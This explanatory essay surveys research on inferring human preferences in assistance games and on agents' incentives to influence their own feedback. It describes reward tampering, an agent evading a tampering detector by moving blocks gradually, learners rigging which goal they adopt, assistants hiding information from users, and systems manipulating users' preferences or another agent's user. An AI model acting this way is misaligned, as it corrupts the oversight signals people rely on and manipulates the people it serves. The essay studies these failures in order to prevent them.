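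The ambiguity becomes dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose an old kettle makes tea nine times in ten and causes a flood the tenth time. The person values tea at 1 and a flood at −1, so using the kettle is worth 0.8 to her on average. A reward function that values tea at 0 and a flood at 8 has the same average and predicts the same behaviour. The mistake is harmless with this kettle, but an agent that learned the second function would buy a new kettle that always floods over one that always makes tea.

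Skalse and colleagues proved that if the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action, and some actions' chances of leading to each outcome change in a new environment, then the learned reward for those actions may have any average value there. They suggest combining data sources whose ambiguities differ, though most sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment. Data from several environments would help more.

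### A goal and a way of planning

So far the agent has known how the person turns her goal into actions. Without that knowledge, a single reach for the kettle could be evidence for tea, evidence against it, or no evidence at all. In the earlier example, the agent assumed β = 2 and raised its probability for tea from 0.5 to 0.88. If it instead assumes β = 0, meaning that she chooses at random, the probability stays at 0.5. If it assumes β = −2, meaning that she tends to pick whatever suits her worse, the probability falls to 0.12.

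More observations don't distinguish a tea drinker with β = 2 from a coffee drinker with β = −2. Both reach for the kettle 88 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 after any number of reaches.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalised this. They call the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour a *planner*. A planner contains all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. Behaviour can only ever constrain the pair of planner and reward function together, and for any reward function there is some planner that yields the observed behaviour. Suppose a person always reaches for the kettle. Four of the pairs that fit are these:

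| What she wants | How she plans | What a helpful agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | Picks the best action | Make tea |
| Coffee | Picks the worst action | Make coffee |
| Nothing | Reaches for the kettle whatever she wants | Nothing in particular |
| To reach for the kettle | Picks whatever is most rewarding right now | Keep the kettle within reach, with or without tea |

Observing behaviour in more environments doesn't help here, because a planner that ignores the reward function can prescribe any behaviour in any number of environments. It did help Cao and colleagues, but their method assumed that both people planned in the same known way. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever an agent does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour gives it at least half the worst possible regret.

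Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this result holds even if the observer prefers simple hypotheses, a preference that usually removes results like this. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the person's behaviour can be run to reproduce that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The last two pairs in the table add almost nothing to that program, so they are among the simplest that fit. The third, for example, adds only the instruction "output this behaviour" and a reward of zero.

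The planner and reward pair that people would recognise as correct probably takes more bits to describe than a degenerate pair, because it has to include facts about bias that the principal's behaviour alone doesn't settle. For example, anchoring is a bias in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for something. In one experiment, the number was the last digits of each person's social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The correct pair would have to specify how strong the effect is for each, and which part of the price was bias and which part was taste. If that took even 100 more bits than a degenerate pair, a prior that halves with each bit would favour the degenerate pair by about 10^30 to 1.

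Reversing both the planner and the reward function, as in the second row, adds only a few bits. If it added ten, an agent would consider the correct pair about a thousand times more likely than the reversed one and would act almost as if it were certain of it. If the two pairs were equally probable, their rewards would cancel out and the agent would have no reason to help.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a weakness in the argument. They could prove that the degenerate pairs are simple but not that the correct pair is complex, because nobody has a formal definition of the correct pair. As evidence that it is complex, they note that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule. Their result also depends on the programming language. In a sufficiently odd language, the correct pair would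 be the shortest program, but someone would have to know the correct pair to design that language.

This ambiguity matters because an agent uses preferences to decide what to do. "She wants tea and plans well" and "she wants coffee and plans badly" can predict the same behaviour, but an agent trying to help her would serve tea if it believed the first and coffee if it believed the second. The same kind of ambiguity would be harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay about the result, points out that when two theories make identical predictions, which one is right doesn't matter in practice.

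People regularly infer one another's preferences and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they could not have learned from observation alone. Designers also have to build such assumptions into a system that infers goals. Kosoy's formula for inferring a goal does this by favouring goals that a person serves better than chance.

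### Learning how people plan

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming it. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because the student underestimated the work. An observer who assumed ordinary noisy rationality could not distinguish this from a wish to finish even later. An observer who attributed the delay to a taste for short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

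Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning the planner with no assumptions, so Shah and colleagues made two. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and either that she plans fairly well or that the observer knows what she wanted in some of the tasks. The second version offers a way around the problem Everitt and colleagues raised, that a robot which never observes the true goal can't learn how goals lead to behaviour. It works like this:

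1. Collect behaviour from tasks in which the person's reward function is known.
2. Train a neural network that takes a map and a reward function as input and predicts what the person will do.
3. Freeze the network, give it behaviour from a new task, and adjust the reward function until the prediction matches.

The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around a grid with rewards and hazards. Some were overconfident and walked along the edge of a danger zone. Others were too cautious, could see only nearby rewards, or gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one.

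Learning the planner gave better reward estimates than making a wrong assumption about it. But a neural network only approximates planning, and using one instead of an exact planning algorithm reduced accuracy by much more than learning the bias improved it. This happened even in the easier version, where the true rewards of some tasks were available. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, agents would need to compromise between learning from data and building in known human biases.

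A better network would lose less, but the requirement for known goals is harder to remove. Someone has to decide what the student wanted in the training tasks, and that decision is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong, as Shah and colleagues say, because people may use different rules of thumb in different areas of life.

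### Irrational people can be easier to read

Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that biases can make a goal easier to infer. In one of their examples, a person could collect one of two rewards by passing close to a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from her behaviour. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger.

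To infer how much an optimistic principal values a reward, the observer has to know that she underestimates the risk of pursuing it. Suppose that an accident would mean a loss of 100, and that she believes the risk is 1 per cent when it is really 10 per cent. A reward worth 4 is then enough to tempt her, because 0.99 × 4 is more than the loss of 1 she expects. An observer who assumes she knows the true risk would wrongly conclude that the reward is worth more than 11 to her, because 0.9 times its value would have to exceed an expected loss of 10. Chan, Critch and Dragan found that the wrong model of a person harms the inference far more than her irrationality does.

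### How wrong can the model be?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error does. Behaviour often won't reveal the error. The formula of Cao and colleagues gives a reward function for any behaviour and any discount factor, so an agent that assumes the wrong discount factor will never see behaviour that contradicts it. The impatient sister, for example, wants only tea and discounts at 0.5. An agent that assumes 0.9 can explain everything she does by adding that she loses 0.16 for every step on the sofa, 0.4 for every step spent waiting in the kitchen and 0.56 for walking back. The agent has mistaken her impatience for a dislike of things like sitting on the sofa, and might try to help by keeping her off it.

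Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin by showing that a nearly correct model of a person doesn't guarantee a nearly correct inferred goal. In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, they could take any assumed model and any finite set of demonstrations and construct a person who would be likely to produce those demonstrations and who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, for every goal and in every situation. Yet the squared error in the inferred goal would be more than half the largest possible. The constructed person's probabilities differ from the model's only at the precise actions in the data. Such a person would have to be likely to turn the wheel by exactly 31.4 degrees but very unlikely to turn it by 31.3, so Hong and colleagues don't expect real people to behave this way.

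Their second answer is more hopeful. It assumes that the person's choices respond smoothly to her goal, roughly in the sense that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. Here it measures how far the model's predictions are from her real behaviour in the situations she encounters. The constant c measures how sharply her behaviour depends on her goal. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, and halving D halves that limit. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward in simple grid tasks and a game about landing a spacecraft. They tested both simulated biases and a bias derived from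 real people's play.

This is good evidence that work on better human models pays off, but the theorem assumes that the data identify the goal uniquely. Hong and colleagues treat the problems of Ng and Russell as a separate matter, and their bound does not cover Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either. They measure error in the goal's parameters rather than the resulting harm, because in some environments a slight disagreement about reward leads to a large difference in outcome. They suggest that better measures of the distance between reward functions would improve the analysis. Skalse and several co-authors proposed one such measure in 2024, and Skalse and Alessandro Abate published two other studies of misspecification in 2023 and 2024. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites both of those studies.

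### Mistaking a worker for a teacher

Because a robot in an assistance game gains by expecting the person to teach, it may expect teaching from someone who isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the robot expects the wrong kind of person. A *literal* person just does the task, while a *pedagogic* one chooses actions that will inform the robot. A robot is called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it expects.

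In one illustration, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and must infer whether it may cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that the grass is forbidden. After seeing her take the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes she is a literal person, raises that probability to two thirds. A pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching, becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, but it may be wrong if she was merely walking to work.

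Milli and Dragan proved that this error is never the better one to make. A literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person, in any game where both share a payoff. The proof compares three pairs:

- A teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would.
- The literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person.
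- The pedagogic robot therefore does no better with her than the literal robot, which in turn does no better with her than with a teacher.

They then used data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Each person moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. People earned two cents per point. In one condition, they were paid only for their own score. In the other, they also received the points of a learner who would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid.

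As the proof predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, though not significantly. This was more surprising because the pedagogic robot used a respected cognitive science model that researchers had fitted to these same demonstrations.

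Part of the explanation is that people who try to teach don't all do it in the same way. The literal model fit 89.7 per cent of people in the literal condition better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That fall was too small to explain the result with real people, so they must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

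Milli and Dragan showed that one model of a person can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring goals. Their example has two goals, three possible actions and nine recorded choices. The first model assigns the recorded choices four times the probability that the second does, but the probability of inferring all nine goals correctly is 0.125 with the first model and 0.148 with the second. The second model's worst mistake is to underestimate how often people with one of the goals take an action that nobody with the other goal ever takes. This makes its predictions worse without harming its inferences, because the action identifies the goal even if the model underestimates how common it is. Tuning a human model to predict people well therefore does not necessarily improve an agent's understanding of what they want.

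### Is there one goal to find?

All of these results assume that some θ exists and that the person acts on it. Spizzirri (2026) rejects this assumption in the preprint *The Specification Trap*. He draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often *incommensurable*, meaning that they can't be ranked on a common scale. A reward function puts every outcome on one scale, so if Berlin is right, no reward function can represent a person's values completely, and anyone who builds an assistance game to estimate one is taking a position in moral philosophy.

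A robot with a Boltzmann model of human choice can't represent incommensurability, where neither of two options is better but they are not equal either. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a job as a doctor and a job as a musician, and picks each with equal probability. The robot concludes that she values the two equally. The orchestra then offers a slightly higher salary, worth 0.5 units to her judging by her other choices. With β = 2, the robot predicts that she will now choose music 73 per cent of the time. If she still picks each job equally often, the robot has to conclude that she doesn't care about money after all, or that she chooses carelessly.

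The usual technical reply is to keep several objectives and discard only the options that are worse on all of them. Spizzirri grants that this is an improvement but argues that it only postpones the problem, because the system eventually has to act. It can then apply hidden weights, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and he says that asking does not scale. Asking seems a better solution than he allows. A robot in an assistance game is designed to ask when a question is worth the interruption, and most of what a household robot does involves no conflict between liberty and mercy. But the robot would treat the answer as a report of a θ that already existed. If the person is making up her mind as she answers, she may answer the same question differently tomorrow, and the robot would attribute the difference to noise.

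People also learn what they want by trying things, whereas the standard game assumes they know θ from the start. Someone who orders tea on her first day at a new café may only be curious. If so, the probability that she prefers tea should stay at 0.5, but a robot with β = 2 raises it to 0.88. Hadfield-Menell's study of people who are still discovering their options' payoffs shows that the framework can handle this if designers model the person as a learner. This makes the planner more complicated, and the robot then has to distinguish taste from curiosity as well as from bias.

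People may not have settled preferences on some matters. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their values, and an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other. The answers an agent gets by asking people what they want therefore depend partly on how it asks, which becomes a larger problem if the agent can choose the wording.

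### Several principals

A principal can be a group, such as a household or a company, whose members want different things. Suppose Ann always wants tea and Ben always wants coffee, but the robot's records don't show who made which drink. The robot sees tea and coffee made equally often and concludes that its principal has no preference, though both people have a strong one. With three people, even an accurate vote count can mislead it. If one person ranks tea, coffee and cocoa in that order, the second ranks coffee, cocoa and tea, and the third ranks cocoa, tea and coffee, then a majority prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. No single reward function can represent all three majority preferences, and the best-fitting Boltzmann model gives all three drinks the same value.

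Keeping separate records solves the first problem, and the robot could then learn a goal for each person. To act for both, it also needs to know how Ann's gains compare with Ben's, which it can't learn from their behaviour. In the Boltzmann formula, β always appears multiplied by the value of an action, so someone who cares a little and chooses carefully behaves exactly like someone who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly.

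Suppose Ann reaches for the kettle 88 per cent of the time and Ben reaches for the coffee machine 73 per cent of the time, and the robot can make only one pot. If it assumes β = 2 for both, it will infer that the right drink matters twice as much to Ann as to Ben, and make tea. But if Ben's β is actually 0.5, because he is half asleep in the mornings, the right drink matters twice as much to him as to Ann, and the robot should make coffee. A robot that gives everyone the same β therefore favours whoever chooses most consistently. Designers can instead rescale each person's preferences to a common range, or give each person a veto, but these are decisions about fairness that more observation cannot settle.

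### Preference models as approximations

Researchers who work with these models mostly don't claim that people have a fixed reward function and act on it with Boltzmann noise. Hong and colleagues say that noisy rationality has many successful applications but that researchers have begun to find its limits, and their theorem gives one reason to keep refining the model. Skalse and colleagues don't need to know the true reward function, as long as every function that fits the data leads to the same decision. Even Armstrong and Mindermann call economists' practice of inferring preferences from choices "often an acceptable approximation", and they see room for useful assumptions between full rationality and none.

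Spizzirri similarly concedes that a fixed specification of values is often adequate for a tool with a bounded task and human oversight, but he objects to relying on one in an autonomous system that changes its environment. This agrees with what Skalse and colleagues proved about changed environments. An agent that has watched someone choose drinks for a year can bring her the right one even if it is wrong about why she chose them. But it may be badly wrong when it designs her a new kitchen, because her past choices didn't distinguish the goal it inferred from the one she has.

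Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work in which a mistaken model of a person's reward function led to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. More data can make this worse, because Bayes' rule concentrates probability on whichever available goal fits best, even if all of them are wrong. Including many planners as well as many goals in the model can reduce the danger. So can having the agent act cautiously in surroundings unlike those it learned in, as the robot in Lavaland did. Both measures leave the agent less sure of what people want, and so less useful to them until it has asked.

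## Can the agent influence the evidence it learns from?

An agent that has to find out what someone wants may be able to influence the evidence it learns from. In most of the examples so far, a robot infers what a person wants from what she does, such as reaching for the kettle. But the robot acts in the same kitchen, so it could hide the coffee, ask a leading question or talk her into wanting tea. Whether it has a reason to do any of this depends on how its goal is connected to its evidence.

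### A diagram of direct learning

Everitt and colleagues look for such reasons with *causal influence diagrams*. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it acts. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. If every chain from the thing to the reward passes through one of the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the thing is to make it more informative. A diagram can rule out a motive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow marks only a possible effect.

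If an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can edit the file that stores its reward function, it may have a reason to do so, because the edit can affect its reward without any later action in between.

In direct learning, the design that includes assistance games, the reward depends on the person's true preferences. With two robot actions, the diagram for the kitchen has these arrows:

- from her preferences to the data, meaning what she says and does
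- from the robot's first action to the same data
- from the data to the robot's second action, as a dotted arrow
- from the second action to the state of the kitchen
- from the state of the kitchen, and from her preferences, to the reward

The data can affect the reward only through the robot's second action. This requires that the data affect the world only through what the robot does. If a shop also read the robot's notes and delivered whatever they listed, the robot could have a reason to falsify them. The data must also be informative only about the principal's preferences. Otherwise, the robot might provoke her just to learn about other things from her reaction. Finally, the data must not enter the reward directly, a condition that fails under the recording hypothesis.

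If all three conditions hold, the agent may have an incentive to make the data more informative about the user's preferences, but it has no other incentive to influence the data. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with another version of their diamond grid, in which the agent starts with a reward function that rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and visiting certain other squares changes it arbitrarily. An optimal standard agent changes the function so that it rewards both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. A direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user first and then collects diamonds.

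The first condition is hard to meet when the evidence is behaviour. In an assistance game, a person's actions change the world as well as informing the robot. When she reaches for the kettle, the robot learns about her goal, but she also gets the water boiled. The robot could therefore have a reason to steer her actions for their effects.

An agent can do harm even when it seeks only better data. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. In the earlier kitchen example, asking was worth 0.8 and serving tea after one reach for the kettle was worth 0.64. Suppose the robot would have to wake the person to ask, and it assigns this a penalty of 0.2 when she would assign 3. It wakes her, and asking turns out to be worth −2. With the correct penalty, it would have let her sleep. But how much she minds being woken is one of her preferences, and the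 robot has to rely on its prior until it learns it.

### Steering which goal it learns

Other designs give the agent a stronger reason to interfere, because what it does helps to decide which goal counts as the right one. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, treat a learning process as a rule that takes everything the agent has done and seen and returns a probability for each reward function. The process is *uninfluenceable* if it has the form

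P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the agent's history and μ is a possible environment. The environment determines which goal is right, and the history is only evidence about which environment the agent is in. A process is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over the possible outcomes, is the same whatever it does. Otherwise it is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

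One example is a child who will adopt whichever career the first parent it asks recommends. A banker's goal is easy to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, while a doctor's yields 1. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask, and it asks the mother. It would ask her even if doing so reduced its reward by 1, because it would still get 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. With that penalty, however, asking the mother is worse than asking the father by both standards. It is worth 9 instead of 10 by the banker's standard, and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's.

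Now suppose that each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. The odds are even whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice still decides its career. A chess example shows the harm this kind of influence can do. A coin decides whether an agent will play white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half with or without the swap. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

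Armstrong and colleagues proved that, given a large enough set of possible environments, any unriggable process has the same average results as some uninfluenceable one, but the matching process can be strange. In the example of the coin-toss parents, if both would answer "banker", the right goal under that process is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

They also trained agents on a small grid. Money lay north of the start and a stethoscope south, the father stood one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and each step cost 0.1. The mother's answer counted as correct. When the parents were certain to disagree, with the mother saying "banker", the agent went to ask for an answer it could already predict and scored 9.5, although going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. When both were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither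 and took the money, because the rule left its goal as an even mixture of the two careers until it asked. It scored 4.9 under that mixed goal and −0.1 under the correct one. When each parent was equally likely to name either career, the agent asked the father, who was nearer, and scored 2.45 under the correct goal. Asking the mother would have scored 5.0.

An assistance game avoids these problems if the agent solves it exactly, because θ exists before the agent acts, and updating by Bayes' rule reveals θ without changing it. But the designers must settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They add that a rule such as "ask a parent" needs definitions of "asking" and "parent", which is a form of the pointers problem.

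### What she would have said

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the goal on something the agent can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to pursue whatever goal is written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own goal. It can't change the goal if the instruction refers to what someone wrote there an hour ago. The instruction can also refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on. The agent then gains nothing by writing a message, because the message isn't evidence about what would otherwise have been there.

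The general method is to choose a fixed safe policy and define the goal as whatever the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. On the grid, the safe policy was to walk to the mother, so the goal became whatever she would say. An agent with this goal could act without asking her if it already knew what she would say.

According to Everitt and colleagues, this approach has an advantage over direct learning, which requires the designers to specify a human model. The agent can learn from experience what the person would have said, provided her instructions are produced in the same way in the actual and hypothetical cases. Both approaches can require a lot of computation. The counterfactual agent may also ignore a real instruction that she would not have given under the safe policy. If she comes to like good coffee because the robot bought some, the agent's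 goal won't reflect that, because it is based on what she would have said if the robot had stayed in the cupboard. Someone also has to choose the policy, and a policy of walking to the mother already determines which parent counts.

### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) keeps a feedback signal but changes which action it applies to. The agent learns from *approval*, a supervisor's score for an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account, so it only has to choose the highest-scoring action at each step. Normally the supervisor scores the action the agent just took, so an action that corrupts the score can raise its own score. In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score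 the other, and learns only about the action that was scored.

Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score. With ordinary approval, working scores 1 and pressing scores 10, so the agent learns to press. With decoupled approval, if the agent presses the button with probability q, questions about working score 1 + 10q on average and questions about pressing score 10q. Working scores 1 more whatever q is, so the agent learns to work.

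This relies on the button adding the same amount to every score. If an action could overwrite all scores with a constant, no method could learn anything from them. Uesato and colleagues also acknowledge the problem of "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise only their own scores. If the button added 10 only to scores for pressing it, those scores would still average 10q, but scores for working would average 1. Pressing would score higher on average once q passed 0.1. They suspect decoupling can still work if such actions are rare enough at first, which fits this example.

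The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
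|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning / policy gradient) | 26% / 18% | 9.5 / 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning / policy gradient) | 12% / 6% | 11.9 / 13.7 |
| Standard, with rewards it could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

With policy gradient, a common training algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. Agents with ordinary approval tampered when they came across a block on their way to an apple, but they didn't go looking for one. A penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. In 46 per cent of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector.

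The approval scores in this experiment came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, not from people, so they were accurate and plentiful. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never took, and the agents needed about 100 million steps of experience. The experiment is good evidence that decoupling removes an incentive to tamper, but it doesn't show that people could supply the scores.

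### When a helpful assistant hides things

In all these cases, the agent might corrupt what it learns from the person. It can also control what she learns about the world, which affects how she behaves. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues model a person and an assistant who each see only part of the world. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but left her better informed.

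An assistant with no information of its own never needs to interfere with what the person sees. Suppose it installs software on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log she should not run it, and she gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log shows her when it has failed.

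The result changes when the assistant knows something the user doesn't. Suppose she asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only one of the four works with her other software. The assistant knows which one, but it can only remove entries from the list. Removing the three incompatible versions raises her chance of choosing correctly from one in four to certainty. Emmons and colleagues proved that in some games, every optimal pair of policies for the user and the assistant includes this kind of interference with what the user sees.

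Whether the assistant has really withheld information depends on what the person knows about how it behaves. If she knows that it always removes exactly the versions that won't work, she learns more from the short list than she would have from the full one. Emmons and colleagues judge the assistant's whole policy in this way and find that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference. The assistant also has no need to hide entries if it can send her messages without limit or penalty, since it can tell her which version to install. Emmons and colleagues caution that people need time to read real messages and sometimes misunderstand them.

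A second incentive comes from the assistant's need to learn. A person is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster, both with ordinary processors. She cares a lot about whether a machine has ordinary or graphics processors and only a little about its brand. The assistant will later have to choose a machine for her. If it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals the preference it most needs to know. Direct learning permits this wish for more informative data, and here it leads the assistant to show her something false.

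She could remove this incentive by playing optimally, for instance by picking the first machine to signal that she prefers graphics processors, whichever machine she would rather use now. But this requires a code that she and the assistant have agreed on, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. Letting the assistant send her messages isn't enough if she keeps choosing whatever suits her at the moment. If both can send messages, she can state her preference, and there is then an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant hides nothing and she takes what she sees at face value.

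Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. Interference makes her less certain but not systematically wrong. This reasoning doesn't apply to a person who believes a false description of a computer.

The third incentive arises from human error. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her a manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which setting is better. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who reads the manual chooses correctly 73 per cent of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9 per cent of the time when it is 7, for an average value of 3.86. If she reads the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 and chooses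 it 98 per cent of the time, for an average value of 3.93. The assistant therefore does better by withholding the manual, even though neither has private information.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that the manual, the longer document, is easier to misread, but its length does not enter this calculation. The Boltzmann model assumes that people are more careless when little is at stake, and a person who reads only the summary cannot tell when that is the case. If real people don't err in this pattern, an assistant built on the model would withhold information from them for no benefit.

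Their experiment measured how hiding products affects the payoff. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. A simulated person sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some. The assistant hides some products, and the person picks one of the rest, with Boltzmann noise. When the assistant had no private observations, hiding any product lowered the payoff. The assistant gained more from hiding products as it saw more of the second qualities.

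The effect of hiding products also depended on how reliably the person chose. When the assistant sees two second qualities, a person who chooses at random gets 1.00 on average with nothing hidden and 1.21 with four products hidden, at which point the assistant is in effect choosing for her. A person who always picks the best of what she can see gets 1.33 with nothing hidden, 1.35 with one product hidden and 1.21 with four hidden. Hiding one product therefore helps even a careful chooser slightly, but hiding four leaves her worse off because she can no longer use much of what she knows.

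### Someone else's agent

Someone else's agent may interfere with the behaviour that a person's own agent learns from. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes a hypothetical pandemic in which two people each have an AI making vaccines and want different mixtures of two types. Each AI learns what to make by watching the people. One AI can poison the other AI's user so that she gives no feedback, which changes what her AI learns and therefore produces.

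As a remedy, Ward proposed that every agent assume all people want similar things. The other person's choices then tell an agent something about its own principal, and silencing her would waste evidence. Rohin Shah objected in a comment that this could work only temporarily, because once an agent has learned all it can, it loses nothing by manipulating her. Ward agreed that this was a problem and noted that the assumption might be false. The assumption might also lead an agent to use the other person as an "information pump" and interrogate her for everything she could reveal.

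Manipulation damages the evidence for every observer. Ward shows that if a manipulator can make someone behave in any way it likes, and its choice doesn't depend on who she is, observers can learn nothing about what she wants from her behaviour. Even suspecting manipulation weakens the evidence. In the kitchen example, seeing the person reach for the kettle multiplied the odds that she wanted tea by 7.4. If there is an even chance that someone has manipulated her into reaching for it regardless of her goal, the factor drops to about 1.7.

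### When the goal itself changes

Every remedy so far assumes that the agent can learn about the person's preferences but not alter them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the person's preferences θ can change at every step, and the agent's actions can affect how they change. This adds an arrow to the diagram of direct learning, from the agent's action to the person's later preferences. If those later preferences decide the reward, the agent's action can affect the reward through them, with no further action in between, and the agent may have a reason to change what the person wants.

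In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Each showing is worth −100 by his present standards, but +100 once he believes the theories. If the system counts his satisfaction at each moment, the total becomes positive at the third showing, so a system that plans that far ahead gains by converting him. They also proved a more general version for a class of simple cases. If a person's altered preferences can be satisfied better on average than her original ones, a system that maximises her satisfaction from moment to moment will alter them, provided it plans far enough ahead.

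Planning over a shorter period blocks some kinds of influence and encourages others. A system that looks one step ahead can't run a long campaign of persuasion, but it will choose clickbait, because it doesn't account for the user's later loss of trust.

No single policy is best by both of Bob's standards, so someone has to decide which of his preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers and found a fault in each:

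| Whose standards count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to make her easier to satisfy |
| Hers at the end | Manipulation can pay even in a single step |
| Hers at the start | She can't change her mind, or she ends up in a life she has come to dislike |
| Those she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still push her away from them |
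| Hers at each moment, with the AI barred from changing their course | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Hers at each moment, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still lead her away from it |
| All those she could come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

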